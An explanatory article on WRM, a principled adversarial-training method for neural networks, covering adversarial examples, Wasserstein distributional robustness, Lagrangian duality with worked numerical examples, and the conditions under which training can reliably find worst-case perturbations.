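# Principled adversarial training with worst-case perturbations and Lagrangian penalties: what it guarantees for neural networks

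## What is adversarial training, and what would count as a guarantee?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, to inputs altered on purpose to raise its loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. It is used as a defence because alterations too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network misclassify an image, and a network trained on such alterations tends to resist them better. Most versions of the method are supported only by experiments, but the version known as WRM also has theorems. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) introduced WRM in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, posted on the preprint server arXiv, and gave an oral presentation of the paper at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). An extended version, posted in May 2020 with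 Riccardo Volpi as a fourth author, adds smoothness bounds for concrete neural networks and larger experiments.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters and written $\theta$. Given an input $x$, such as the pixel values of a photograph, it returns a probability for each possible label. The loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ compares that output with the correct label $y$. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to $y$, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training examples small. It uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a few examples, computes the gradient (the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter), and changes the parameters slightly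 in the direction that reduces the loss.

With $\theta$ held fixed, the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \ell$, shows how the loss changes as each pixel changes. An attacker can then increase the loss by changing the pixels in the direction of this gradient. Mądry and Kolter point out in their 2018 tutorial slides, *Adversarial Robustness*, that because the network is differentiable, gradient methods can find bad perturbations just as well as good parameters.

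### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly, and that the network gets wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, credited the discovery to earlier work by Szegedy and co-authors and supplied a cheap recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x, y)).$$

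Every pixel moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its slope. One test on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, used $\epsilon = 0.007$, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

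Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the size of the effect to the number of pixels. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\epsilon m n$. With 100,000 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the change is $700m$, though no single input has moved visibly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so it also makes poor training material. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered by the gradient sign method. Training with random noise gave error rates of 86.2% or 90.4% on such digits, depending on the kind of noise. Training on a mix of clean and altered digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

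Two norms are commonly used to measure how small a perturbation $\delta$ is. The max norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any one pixel, and the Euclidean norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They can rank perturbations in opposite orders. An MNIST image has 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a max norm of 0.1 and a Euclidean norm of 2.8, while turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 for both. If all pixels change by the same amount, a guarantee against every perturbation of Euclidean norm at most 1 only covers changes of up to 1/28, or about 0.036, per pixel. WRM mostly uses squared Euclidean distance, so any figure for its robustness should be interpreted with that measure in mind.

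### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as a single min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \ell(\theta; x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution that the data come from, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations, for instance all those with max norm at most $\epsilon$. In the inner maximum, an imagined adversary finds the permitted perturbation of each input that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, training chooses the parameters that make the resulting average loss as small as possible. The order matters because the adversary moves second and knows the parameters. This is constrained adversarial training, in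 which each input can move at most a fixed distance.

The usual tool for the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original input or at a random permitted point near it, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves back to the closest point inside it. After some number of such steps, the training procedure computes the gradient with respect to the parameters at the altered input and updates $\theta$ there. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss.)

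*From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of the online tutorial by Kolter and Mądry, gives a small example. A normally trained convolutional network misclassified about 1% of clean MNIST test digits. Under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1, it misclassified 71%. An identical network trained against that attack misclassified 2.8% under it. Doubling the number of attack steps raised the error only to 2.9%.

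### What an attack leaves open

The 2.8% includes the roughly 0.9% of digits that the network misclassifies without any attack. The rest are digits for which one search procedure, PGD, found a perturbation that causes an error. The share of digits that *some* permitted perturbation would cause the network to misclassify could be higher, because PGD climbs to a nearby peak of the loss and there may be a higher peak elsewhere in the permitted region. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but failing to find one doesn't rule it out. This applies to attacks used in training as well as those used in testing.

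Mądry and colleagues looked for hidden peaks in the loss by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based attacks will do no better, as they conjectured. It is weaker evidence about anything else, and they granted that isolated, much higher maxima could exist. Caution is also warranted because most heuristic defences later failed against suitably powerful attacks, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

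A certificate is a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss or error over all permitted perturbations. If the error under attack is 2.8% and a valid certificate gives a bound of 10%, the worst-case error is between 2.8% and 10%. A bound of 100% error is always valid but useless, so a certificate's tightness matters as much as its validity.

Many certificates for neural networks are pointwise guarantees that a particular input keeps its predicted label under every perturbation up to a stated size. WRM's certificate is instead a distributional guarantee, which requires a way to measure how far a whole collection of data has moved.

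### The Wasserstein distance

Begin with a transport cost $c(z, z_0)$, the price of moving one data point from $z_0$ to $z$. In WRM this is usually the squared Euclidean distance between the two inputs, with an infinite price on changing the label, so that the adversary can alter a picture of a 3 but cannot declare it an 8. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average transport cost of turning one into the other:

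$$W_c(P, Q) = \inf_{M} \; \mathbb{E}_{M}[c(Z, Z')],$$

where $M$ runs over all plans for matching the probability in $P$ with the probability in $Q$.

Suppose the reference distribution has two equally likely points on a line, at 0 and 4, and the altered distribution has them at 1 and 5. One plan moves 0 to 1 and 4 to 5, at a cost of 1 each, so the average is 1. The crossed plan moves 0 to 5 and 4 to 1, at costs of 25 and 9, for an average of 17. The cheaper plan sets the distance, which is 1. (Textbooks often take a square root at the end. Sinha and colleagues do not, so their distances with this cost are in squared units.)

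If the point at 0 stays where it is and the other moves from 4 to about 5.41, the squared distance moved is 2. The moved point carries half of the probability, so the Wasserstein distance is again 1. The definition doesn't require every point to move equally far. In a sample of 10,000 points, one could move a distance of 100 while the other 9,999 stayed put, and the Wasserstein distance would still be 1.

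A distributional guarantee of radius $\rho$ bounds the average loss over every distribution within Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the reference, including those that move some points much farther than others. It therefore also covers an adversary who moves every point a Euclidean distance of at most $\sqrt{\rho}$, because the average transport cost, measured as squared distance, is then at most $\rho$. Sinha and colleagues use this inclusion to bound the average loss on a test set when an adversary may perturb every image. The guarantee does not bound the loss on a single image, which can be very high even when the average is low.

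### A price in place of a limit

WRM also uses a Lagrange multiplier to change how the adversary's budget enters the problem. This standard optimisation device replaces a limit on a quantity with a penalty on it.

Suppose moving an input a distance $d$ raises the loss by $4d$. Under the limit $d \le 1$, the adversary moves the input by 1. If a penalty $\gamma d^2$ replaces the limit, the adversary maximises $4d - \gamma d^2$ and moves the input by $d = 2/\gamma$. This distance is 1 when $\gamma = 2$ and 0.5 when $\gamma = 4$, so a larger $\gamma$ gives smaller perturbations. The distance is no longer set in advance, and it also depends on how steeply the loss rises. For an input where the loss rises by $8d$, setting $\gamma = 2$ gives a move of 2 instead of 1, so the same penalty allows larger perturbations where they raise the loss more.

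WRM trains on this penalised quantity, the highest value of the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost, which is the robust surrogate $\phi_\gamma$.

### Three claims under one word

"Guarantee" covers several different claims in this literature, and a method can have one without the others.

Some guarantees concern the optimiser. Sinha and colleagues prove that WRM's training procedure converges when $\gamma$ exceeds a bound on how fast the loss gradient changes as the input changes. Over $T$ steps, the average squared size of the objective's gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, down to a floor that depends on how accurately the procedure solves the inner problem. Training therefore approaches a stationary point, where no small change to the parameters gives a first-order improvement. This is useful because constrained adversarial training of deep networks generally lacks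 such a proof. But a stationary point can have a high worst-case loss, and the theorem does not bound that loss.

A bound on given data is a number computed for fixed parameters and a fixed dataset, such as 10,000 labelled test images. The average loss stays below this number for every distribution within radius $\rho$ of that dataset. The bound holds for any parameters, even if training did not converge or the network was trained in some other way, so long as one can reliably compute the worst-case penalised perturbations that enter it. It makes no assumption about where the images came from, so it gives no guarantee for the next image.

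That requires a bound on unseen data, where the reference is the population that produced the sample. Sinha and colleagues also prove such a bound. It holds with high probability over the draw of the training sample and includes an extra statistical term, which grows with the complexity of the model class and shrinks as the sample grows. This term reflects a real difficulty. In the training curves that Mądry and Kolter show, ordinary accuracy on new images stays close to accuracy on the training set, but an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack is much lower on new images than on training images.

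## How does a limit on perturbations become a Lagrangian penalty?

The training problem that matches a distributional guarantee of radius $\rho$ places a search over distributions inside the search over parameters:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)].$$

$Q$ is the reference distribution, usually the $n$ training examples with weight $1/n$ each, and $Z$ is an input together with its label. The supremum is the maximum average loss, or the value that the average loss approaches if no distribution reaches it. Operations researchers call this kind of problem distributionally robust optimisation. Even with the parameters fixed, no computer can solve the inner problem by searching directly through every possible $P$, because $P$ can be any distribution over images within the radius.

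The Wasserstein distance suits adversarial perturbations better than some older measures, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. If the reference is a finite set of images, a distribution at finite divergence from it can only reweight those images, so the adversary could never introduce an altered one. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) compares the pixel-brightness histogram of a photograph that had lost contrast with those of the original photograph and a version too dark to show much detail. The original was farther away than the dark version by Kullback–Leibler divergence (5.05 against 2.33), but much nearer by Wasserstein distance (30.7 against 84.0), because the Wasserstein distance counts how far each grey level has to move.

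### The duality theorem

WRM rests on an identity that holds for any reference distribution and any $\rho>0$ when the loss and the transport cost are continuous:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;=\;\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\big\},$$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\,\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}.$$

The left side is a search over distributions. The right side requires only searching around each data point $z_0$ for the highest penalised loss, averaging over the data, and minimising over the single number $\gamma$. For a fixed $\gamma$, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$ equals the highest value of $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]-\gamma W_c(P,Q)$ over all distributions $P$. WRM minimises $\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$, the average robust surrogate.

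Sinha and colleagues credit the result to Blanchet and Murthy's *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016). Blanchet and Murthy wanted to bound quantities such as an insurer's probability of ruin when the model used to calculate them is wrong. Gao and Kleywegt independently posted a very similar theorem a few days later.

### One data point, worked through

Let the loss be $z^2/2$, with a single data point at 1 and transport cost $(z-1)^2$. The unperturbed loss is 1/2. With $\gamma=2$, the adversary maximises $z^2/2-2(z-1)^2$. The derivative, $z-4(z-1)$, is zero at $z=4/3$, where the transport cost is $\hat\rho=1/9$. The loss at this point is 8/9, and subtracting the penalty of 2/9 leaves $\phi=2/3$. Adding $\gamma\hat\rho=2/9$ back to $\phi$ recovers the loss of 8/9 at $z=4/3$.

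| $\gamma$ | Perturbed point | Achieved radius $\hat\rho$ | Surrogate $\phi$ | Worst-case loss $\phi+\gamma\hat\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8/7 | 1/49 | 4/7 | 32/49 |
| 2 | 4/3 | 1/9 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The theorem implies that no distribution within Wasserstein distance 1/9 of the data has an average loss above 8/9, even if it spreads the point's probability over many places. We can confirm this directly. With $z=1+d$, the loss is $1/2+d+d^2/2$. If the average of $d^2$ is at most $\rho$, the average of $d$ is at most $\sqrt\rho$, so the average loss is at most $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2/2$, which equals 8/9 at $\rho=1/9$.

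For any $\gamma$ above 1/2, the perturbed point is $2\gamma/(2\gamma-1)$ and the surrogate is $\gamma/(2\gamma-1)$. Both grow without limit as $\gamma$ falls towards 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the penalised loss simplifies to $z-1/2$, which has no maximum, and below 1/2 the loss curves upward faster than the penalty curves downward. The surrogate is therefore infinite for every $\gamma\le1/2$. (For neural networks, a similar comparison of curvatures decides whether gradient ascent can find the worst case.)

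Gao and Kleywegt define a growth rate, the limiting ratio of the rise in loss to the transport cost far from the data. Here it is 1/2, and the surrogate is infinite whenever $\gamma$ is below it. If the loss outgrows every multiple of the cost, as a fourth power outgrows a squared distance, the surrogate is infinite at every $\gamma$. Blanchet and Murthy point out that the worst-case loss is then infinite however small the radius.

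The adversary achieves this by moving a tiny share of the probability very far. Suppose the cost in the example were the plain distance $|z-1|$. A budget of $\rho$ would then allow the adversary to move a share $q$ of the probability by $\rho/q$, raising the average loss by more than $\rho^2/(2q)$, which grows without limit as $q$ shrinks. For this reason, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) exclude such costs from their study of squared error in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*. Images avoid this problem when the loss is continuous, because pixel values lie in a closed, bounded set, where a continuous loss can't become infinite.

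### Why the search splits by data point

Suppose the adversary may exceed the budget, but pays $\gamma$ for each unit of transport over it and gets a refund of $\gamma$ for each unit left unspent. The adversary's objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]+\gamma\,\big(\rho-W_c(P,Q)\big).$$

For a distribution within the budget, the second term is zero or positive, so the new objective is at least the average loss. Its maximum over all distributions is therefore an upper bound on the constrained worst case, whatever the value of $\gamma$. This half of the theorem, called weak duality, needs almost no assumptions.

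The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average of $c(z,z_0)$ over all transport plans. Because it is subtracted, the adversary can choose the plan along with the distribution, and so decides where each data point's probability goes. The adversary then maximises the average of $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$ over the data points. Each point's destination can be chosen independently, so the maximum of the average is the average of the separate maxima, $\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$. A fixed limit on the Wasserstein distance prevents this separation, because moving one image further leaves less of the allowed distance for the others.

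Suppose the data are two equally likely points, at 1 and 3, and $\gamma$ is still 2. The point at 1 moves to 4/3 as before. The point at 3 moves to 4, where the transport cost is 1 and the loss is 8, so its surrogate is 6. The average surrogate is 10/3, the achieved radius is 5/9, and the average loss after the moves is $10/3+2\times5/9=40/9$. Using the same $\gamma$ for both points gives the best division of the total budget between them for a radius of 5/9, without having to work out that division separately.

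Exchanging the maximum and the average is always valid for a finite dataset. With infinitely many data points it takes more care, because the destinations chosen for the points must together form a valid distribution. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that the formula holds for every positive radius exactly when the exchange is valid for every positive penalty multiplier.

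### Why the best price leaves no gap

The proof by Zhang and colleagues treats the worst-case loss as a curve in $\rho$. For fixed $\gamma$, the bound $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$ is a straight line with slope $\gamma$ that never passes below the curve. In the one-point example, the curve is $(1+\sqrt\rho)^2/2$. For $\gamma=2$ the line is $2\rho+2/3$, which touches the curve at $\rho=1/9$. For $\gamma=1$ it is $\rho+1$, which touches the curve at $\rho=1$. At $\rho=1/9$ the second line has height $10/9$, which is a valid but loose upper bound on the true value of $8/9$.

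Minimising over $\gamma$ selects the lowest line at the chosen radius. The lowest lines trace the curve exactly if it is concave, meaning that it never lies below a straight line drawn between two of its points. It is concave because we can mix any distribution within radius $\rho_1$ half and half with any distribution within $\rho_2$. The mixture's average loss is the mean of their two average losses, and its distance from the data is at most the mean of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. So the worst-case loss at the mean radius is at least the mean of the two worst-case losses. This argument assumes nothing about the shape of $\ell$, so the curve is concave even when a neural network gives $\ell$ many peaks.

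The best $\gamma$ is thus the slope of the worst-case loss, plotted against the radius, at the chosen radius. If the curve has a kink there, several values of $\gamma$ are optimal. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the same relation to measure how sensitive a decision is to small changes in the distribution.

Gao and Kleywegt reach the result by differentiating the bound with respect to $\gamma$. A small increase in $\gamma$ lowers each surrogate in proportion to the transport cost at its worst-case point, so the derivative of $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\phi_\gamma]$ is $\rho-\hat\rho$, where $\hat\rho$ is the average of these costs. The derivative is zero when the worst-case perturbations use exactly the budget $\rho$. Blanchet and Murthy's matching condition for an optimum is that the budget is fully used whenever the best $\gamma$ is positive. If the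 best $\gamma$ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the probability to where the loss is highest.

Sometimes no penalty $\gamma$ forces the adversary to use exactly the allowed radius. Suppose the loss is 0 around a single data point and jumps to 1 at distance 2, a squared distance of 4. For $\gamma$ above 1/4, the penalty for moving exceeds the gain in loss, so the point stays and $\hat\rho=0$. For $\gamma$ below 1/4, the whole point moves and $\hat\rho=4$. To use a radius of 1, the adversary moves a quarter of the point's probability and leaves the rest, for an average loss of 1/4. The dual formula gives the same value at $\gamma=1/4$, where moving and staying are equally good. Gao and Kleywegt prove that if $N$ data points have a worst-case distribution, they have one that splits at most one point and is therefore supported on at most $N+1$ points. WRM avoids these jumps in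 $\hat\rho$ when $\gamma$ is large enough relative to the curvature of the loss, because each data point then has a single best destination.

If a distribution is within the budget but is not the worst case, its expected loss falls below the dual bound by the sum of two terms, which *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations* (2026) calls the priced budget slack and the priced response error. In the one-point example with $\rho=1/9$ and $\gamma=2$, leaving the data point at 1 gives a loss of 1/2, which is 7/18 below the worst case. The priced budget slack is the unused budget of 1/9 multiplied by $\gamma$, which is 4/18. The priced response error is the surrogate, 2/3, minus the penalised loss at the unmoved point, 1/2, which is 3/18. At the optimal $\gamma$, a distribution within the budget is a worst case exactly when both terms are zero.

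### Linear losses and penalties on the gradient

The surrogate has a simple form when the loss is linear in the input. Let its gradient be a constant vector $w$, and let the cost be squared Euclidean distance. Moving the input by $\delta$ changes the penalised loss by $w\cdot\delta-\gamma\|\delta\|^2$. The best move is $\delta=w/(2\gamma)$, which gives

$$\phi_\gamma=\ell+\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\gamma},\qquad \hat\rho=\frac{\|w\|^2}{4\gamma^2}.$$

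The adversary has become an ordinary regularisation term, a charge on the size of the weights. For a prescribed radius, one still has to minimise $\gamma\rho+\|w\|^2/(4\gamma)$ over $\gamma$. The minimum is at $\gamma=\|w\|/(2\sqrt\rho)$, and the worst-case loss is

$$\ell+\|w\|\sqrt\rho.$$

A fixed Lagrange multiplier thus penalises the squared norm $\|w\|^2$, while a fixed radius penalises $\|w\|$ itself. If $\|w\|$ doubles, the first penalty quadruples and the second doubles.

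A neural network's loss is not linear in its input, but over a short enough distance it is nearly so. For large $\gamma$ the perturbations are short, and the surrogate is close to

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)+\frac{\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x,y)\|^2}{4\gamma}.$$

In this range, WRM is approximately ordinary training with an added penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels, so it favours parameters for which small changes to an image barely change the loss.

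The curvature bound $L$ limits the error of this approximation. Because the loss departs from its linear approximation by at most $L\|\delta\|^2/2$, the increase from $\ell$ to $\phi_\gamma$ lies between $\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2/(4\gamma+2L)$ and $\|\nabla_x\ell\|^2/(4\gamma-2L)$ whenever $\gamma>L/2$ and the input can move freely. At $\gamma=10L$, the approximate penalty is within about 5% of the true increase, but the error can be large when $\gamma$ is close to $L/2$. In the one-point example, where $L=1$, the approximate surrogate is 0.625 at $\gamma=2$, where the true value is 0.667, and 0.75 at $\gamma=1$, where the true value is 1.

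For a prescribed radius, minimising over $\gamma$ as before, but with the mean squared gradient norm in place of $\|w\|^2$, gives a penalty of $\sqrt\rho$ times the root-mean-square gradient norm. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) proves a general version of this approximation for smooth losses and shows that it becomes exact as the radius shrinks. However, it is not a certificate, because it holds only in the limit of small radii and gives no true upper bound, as Chu (2026) stresses in *Concave Certificates*. In the one-point example, the approximation is $1/2+\sqrt\rho$, which omits the remaining $\rho/2$. At $\rho=1$ it gives 1.5, while the worst-case loss is 2.

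Chu contrasts this with upper bounds based on a Lipschitz constant, the steepest slope the loss has anywhere. Those bounds are valid but often much too high. For a linear loss, the slope is the same everywhere, so both methods give the exact answer.

### What fixing γ gives up

Sinha and colleagues drop the minimum over $\gamma$, choose one value in advance and train on the average surrogate. They state plainly that this abandons a prescribed radius. In exchange they can keep $\gamma$ high enough for the inner problem to be easy, whereas a large prescribed $\rho$ may call for a price at which it isn't. (Some later methods adjust $\gamma$ as training proceeds.)

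The radius then depends on the trained network. If training reduces the slope of a linear loss from 4 to 1 with $\gamma$ fixed at 2, the achieved radius falls from 1 to 1/16. A small $\hat\rho$ can therefore mean that the network has become less sensitive to its inputs, so it doesn't show that the network is fragile. To compare WRM with constrained adversarial training, Sinha and colleagues trained WRM first, computed its $\hat\rho$ on the training data, and then used $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$ as the distance limit for the competing methods.

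The units of $\gamma$ are loss per unit of transport cost, so its value depends on how the inputs are scaled. Rescaling pixels from the range 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies squared distances by 65,025, so $\gamma$ must be divided by the same number to leave the problem unchanged.

Fixing the penalty $\gamma$ instead of the radius can also change which parameters training selects. Suppose training must choose between two parameter settings, A and B, whose losses are linear in the input. A has loss 1 and slope 4, and B has loss 2.8 and slope 1. At $\gamma=2$ their surrogates are 3 and 2.925, so penalised training selects B, with an achieved radius of 1/16. But A is the better choice at that radius, because its worst-case loss is 2 and B's is 3.05. B is better only at radii above 0.36. Duality gives the exact worst-case loss of the trained network at $\hat\rho$, but it does not imply that the network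 is the best one for that radius.

### A separate limit for every point

Constrained adversarial training, which sets a fixed limit on how far each input can move, also fits the distributional framework, but with a different measure of distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ averages the $p$-th power of the distance moved, minimises this average over transport plans, and takes the $p$-th root. With squared Euclidean cost, $W_c$ is the square of the order-2 distance, so the limit $W_c \le \rho$ is an order-2 radius of $\varepsilon=\sqrt\rho$.

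Higher-order distances give more weight to the longest moves. If the best plan moves half the data by 2 and leaves the rest in place, the order-2 distance is about 1.41 and the order-10 distance is about 1.87. As the order grows, the distance approaches 2, the length of the longest move. The infinity-order distance is the length of the longest move under the plan that makes that length as small as possible.

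A radius of $\varepsilon$ in the infinity-order distance therefore limits every point's movement to $\varepsilon$. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives a short proof that the worst case over distributions within this radius equals the average of the pointwise worst cases. Moving each data point to its own worst permitted position produces a distribution within the radius, so the distributional worst case is at least as high as the pointwise average. Conversely, any distribution within the radius comes from moves no longer than $\varepsilon$, and none of these is worse than the worst permitted move for its point. Zhang and colleagues prove the equality for continuous costs on a broad class of spaces that includes ordinary distances between images. They also construct a discontinuous cost for which the equality fails.

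At order 2 some points may move farther than $\varepsilon$, so the worst-case loss is at least as high as under a fixed limit of $\varepsilon$ for each point. For example, with an order-2 radius of $\sqrt{5/9}\approx0.745$, the adversary moves the data points at 1 and 3 by 1/3 and 1, for an average loss of 4.44. If each point can move by at most 0.745, the average loss is at most 4.27.

Stefansson and colleagues work out this comparison for linear regression with squared error. A linear model with coefficients $\beta$ has residuals $r_i$, the differences between predicted and observed values. Let $\|\beta\|_*$ be the largest change in the prediction that an input perturbation of norm 1 can cause. They prove that, for every order from 2 to infinity, the distributional problem is adversarial regression with a separate movement limit $t_i$ for each sample and a shared constraint on the $t_i$.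 At infinite order every $t_i$ equals $\varepsilon$. At order 2 the constraint covers only their mean square, and the best choice makes each $t_i$ proportional to $|r_i|$, so the samples that the model already fits worst move farthest. The worst-case squared errors are

$$\text{order 2:}\quad\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\Big)^2,\qquad\text{order }\infty:\quad\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i\big(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2.$$

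Expanding the squares shows that the two objectives differ by $2\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ times the gap between the root-mean-square residual and the mean absolute residual. If all residuals have the same size, the gap is zero and the objectives are equal. The gap grows when a few residuals are much larger than the rest.

When perturbations are measured in the max norm, order 2 reproduces the square-root Lasso, an established regression method that favours models with few nonzero coefficients. Stefansson and colleagues show that, despite the different formulas, several of its known properties hold at every order from 2 to infinity. As the sample grows, the error bounds shrink at the same rates for all these orders. A suitable radius can be chosen without knowing how noisy the data are. A large enough radius sets all the coefficients to zero. With more coefficients than samples, a small enough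 radius gives the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly.

These results rely on a linear model, in which a given perturbation changes the prediction by the same amount at every input. For neural networks, the gradient approximation gives a similar contrast at small radii. The penalty is $\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square gradient norm at order 2, and $\varepsilon$ times the mean gradient norm at infinite order. If one image in 100 has a gradient norm of 10 and the others have almost none, the root mean square is about 1 and the mean about 0.1. The order-2 adversary raises the average loss roughly ten times as much as the infinite-order adversary, by using nearly the whole budget on that one image.

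## When can worst-case perturbations be found reliably during training?

WRM trains on the robust surrogate, which requires finding the input that maximises the loss minus the penalty. Gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak, so Sinha and colleagues choose $\gamma$ large enough that this penalised loss has only one peak.

### How the penalty leaves a single peak

Suppose the gradient of the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the input, meaning that moving the input a distance $d$ changes the gradient by at most $Ld$. The loss can then rise above its tangent plane only quadratically:

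$$\ell(\theta;z')\le\ell(\theta;z)+\langle\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z),\,z'-z\rangle+\frac L2\|z'-z\|^2.$$

For the squared Euclidean cost, expanding the square gives an exact formula:

$$\|z'-z_0\|^2=\|z-z_0\|^2+\langle2(z-z_0),\,z'-z\rangle+\|z'-z\|^2.$$

Write $g(z)=\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\|z-z_0\|^2$ for the penalised loss. Subtracting $\gamma$ times the second line from the first gives

$$g(z')\le g(z)+\langle\nabla g(z),\,z'-z\rangle-\Big(\gamma-\frac L2\Big)\|z'-z\|^2.$$

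If $\gamma>L/2$, the last term is negative, so $g$ falls below each of its tangent planes by an amount that grows with the squared distance. This makes $g$ strongly concave. If $\nabla g=0$ at some point, $g$ is lower everywhere else, so gradient ascent can stop only at that point. There is also only one stopping point when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, because that range is a convex set.

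Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\gamma>L$, assuming a 1-strongly convex cost, meaning one that lies above its tangent planes by at least half the squared distance. Their experiments use the squared distance itself, which lies above its tangent planes by the full squared distance, so $\gamma>L/2$ is enough. Values of $\gamma$ above the threshold form the tractable regime.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. $L$ limits curvature in both directions, and only upward curvature can create a second peak. One can therefore also check concavity directly, by computing the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at each training input and confirming that its largest eigenvalue is below $2\gamma$. This check is only approximate, because it measures the curvature at the training input and not along the way to the perturbed one. (The penalised loss of Sinha and colleagues' main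 MNIST network was strongly concave at 98% of training inputs.)

Strong concavity also makes the ascent fast. With a step size of $1/(2\gamma)$, one step of gradient ascent on $g$ simplifies to

$$z\;\leftarrow\;z_0+\frac{\nabla_z\ell(\theta;z)}{2\gamma}.$$

Since the gradient is $L$-Lipschitz, each step multiplies the distance to the peak by at most $L/(2\gamma)$, a linear rate of convergence. In the earlier example with loss $z^2/2$, a data point at 1 and $\gamma=2$, the ascent moves from 1 to 1.25, 1.3125 and then 1.328, approaching 4/3, and each step removes three quarters of the remaining error. The first step always gives the perturbation that would be exact for a linear loss, and later steps correct for curvature.

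At $\gamma=L$ the distance at least halves with each step, so the 15 steps that Sinha and colleagues use in most of their experiments shrink it by a factor of at least 32,768. At $\gamma=0.55L$ each step is only guaranteed to shrink the distance by at least 9%, so 24% of it may remain after 15 steps.

Unlike a Lagrangian penalty, a fixed limit on the perturbation adds no curvature to the loss inside the permitted region, so any extra peaks there remain.

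### The training loop

WRM repeats three steps:

1. Sample a training example $(x_0,y)$.
2. Starting from $x_0$, run gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta;x,y)-\gamma\|x-x_0\|^2$ to get a perturbed input $\hat x$.
3. Compute the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the parameters at $\hat x$, and update $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;\hat x,y)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

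Constrained adversarial training with PGD differs only in step 2, where a projection replaces the penalty. Sinha and colleagues report that a simple TensorFlow implementation of WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training. Step 2 takes the extra time because each ascent step needs another gradient computation through the network.

Step 3 treats $\hat x$ as a constant, although a change in $\theta$ would also change which input is worst. The chain rule justifies this. Let $x^\star(\theta)$ be the exact worst-case input. Changing $\theta$ affects the surrogate directly, through the loss, and indirectly, by moving $x^\star$. The indirect effect is the slope of the penalised loss at $x^\star$ multiplied by the movement of $x^\star$, and the slope at a peak is zero. The transport cost doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it drops out too:

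$$\nabla_\theta\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_0,y)=\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;x^\star,y).$$

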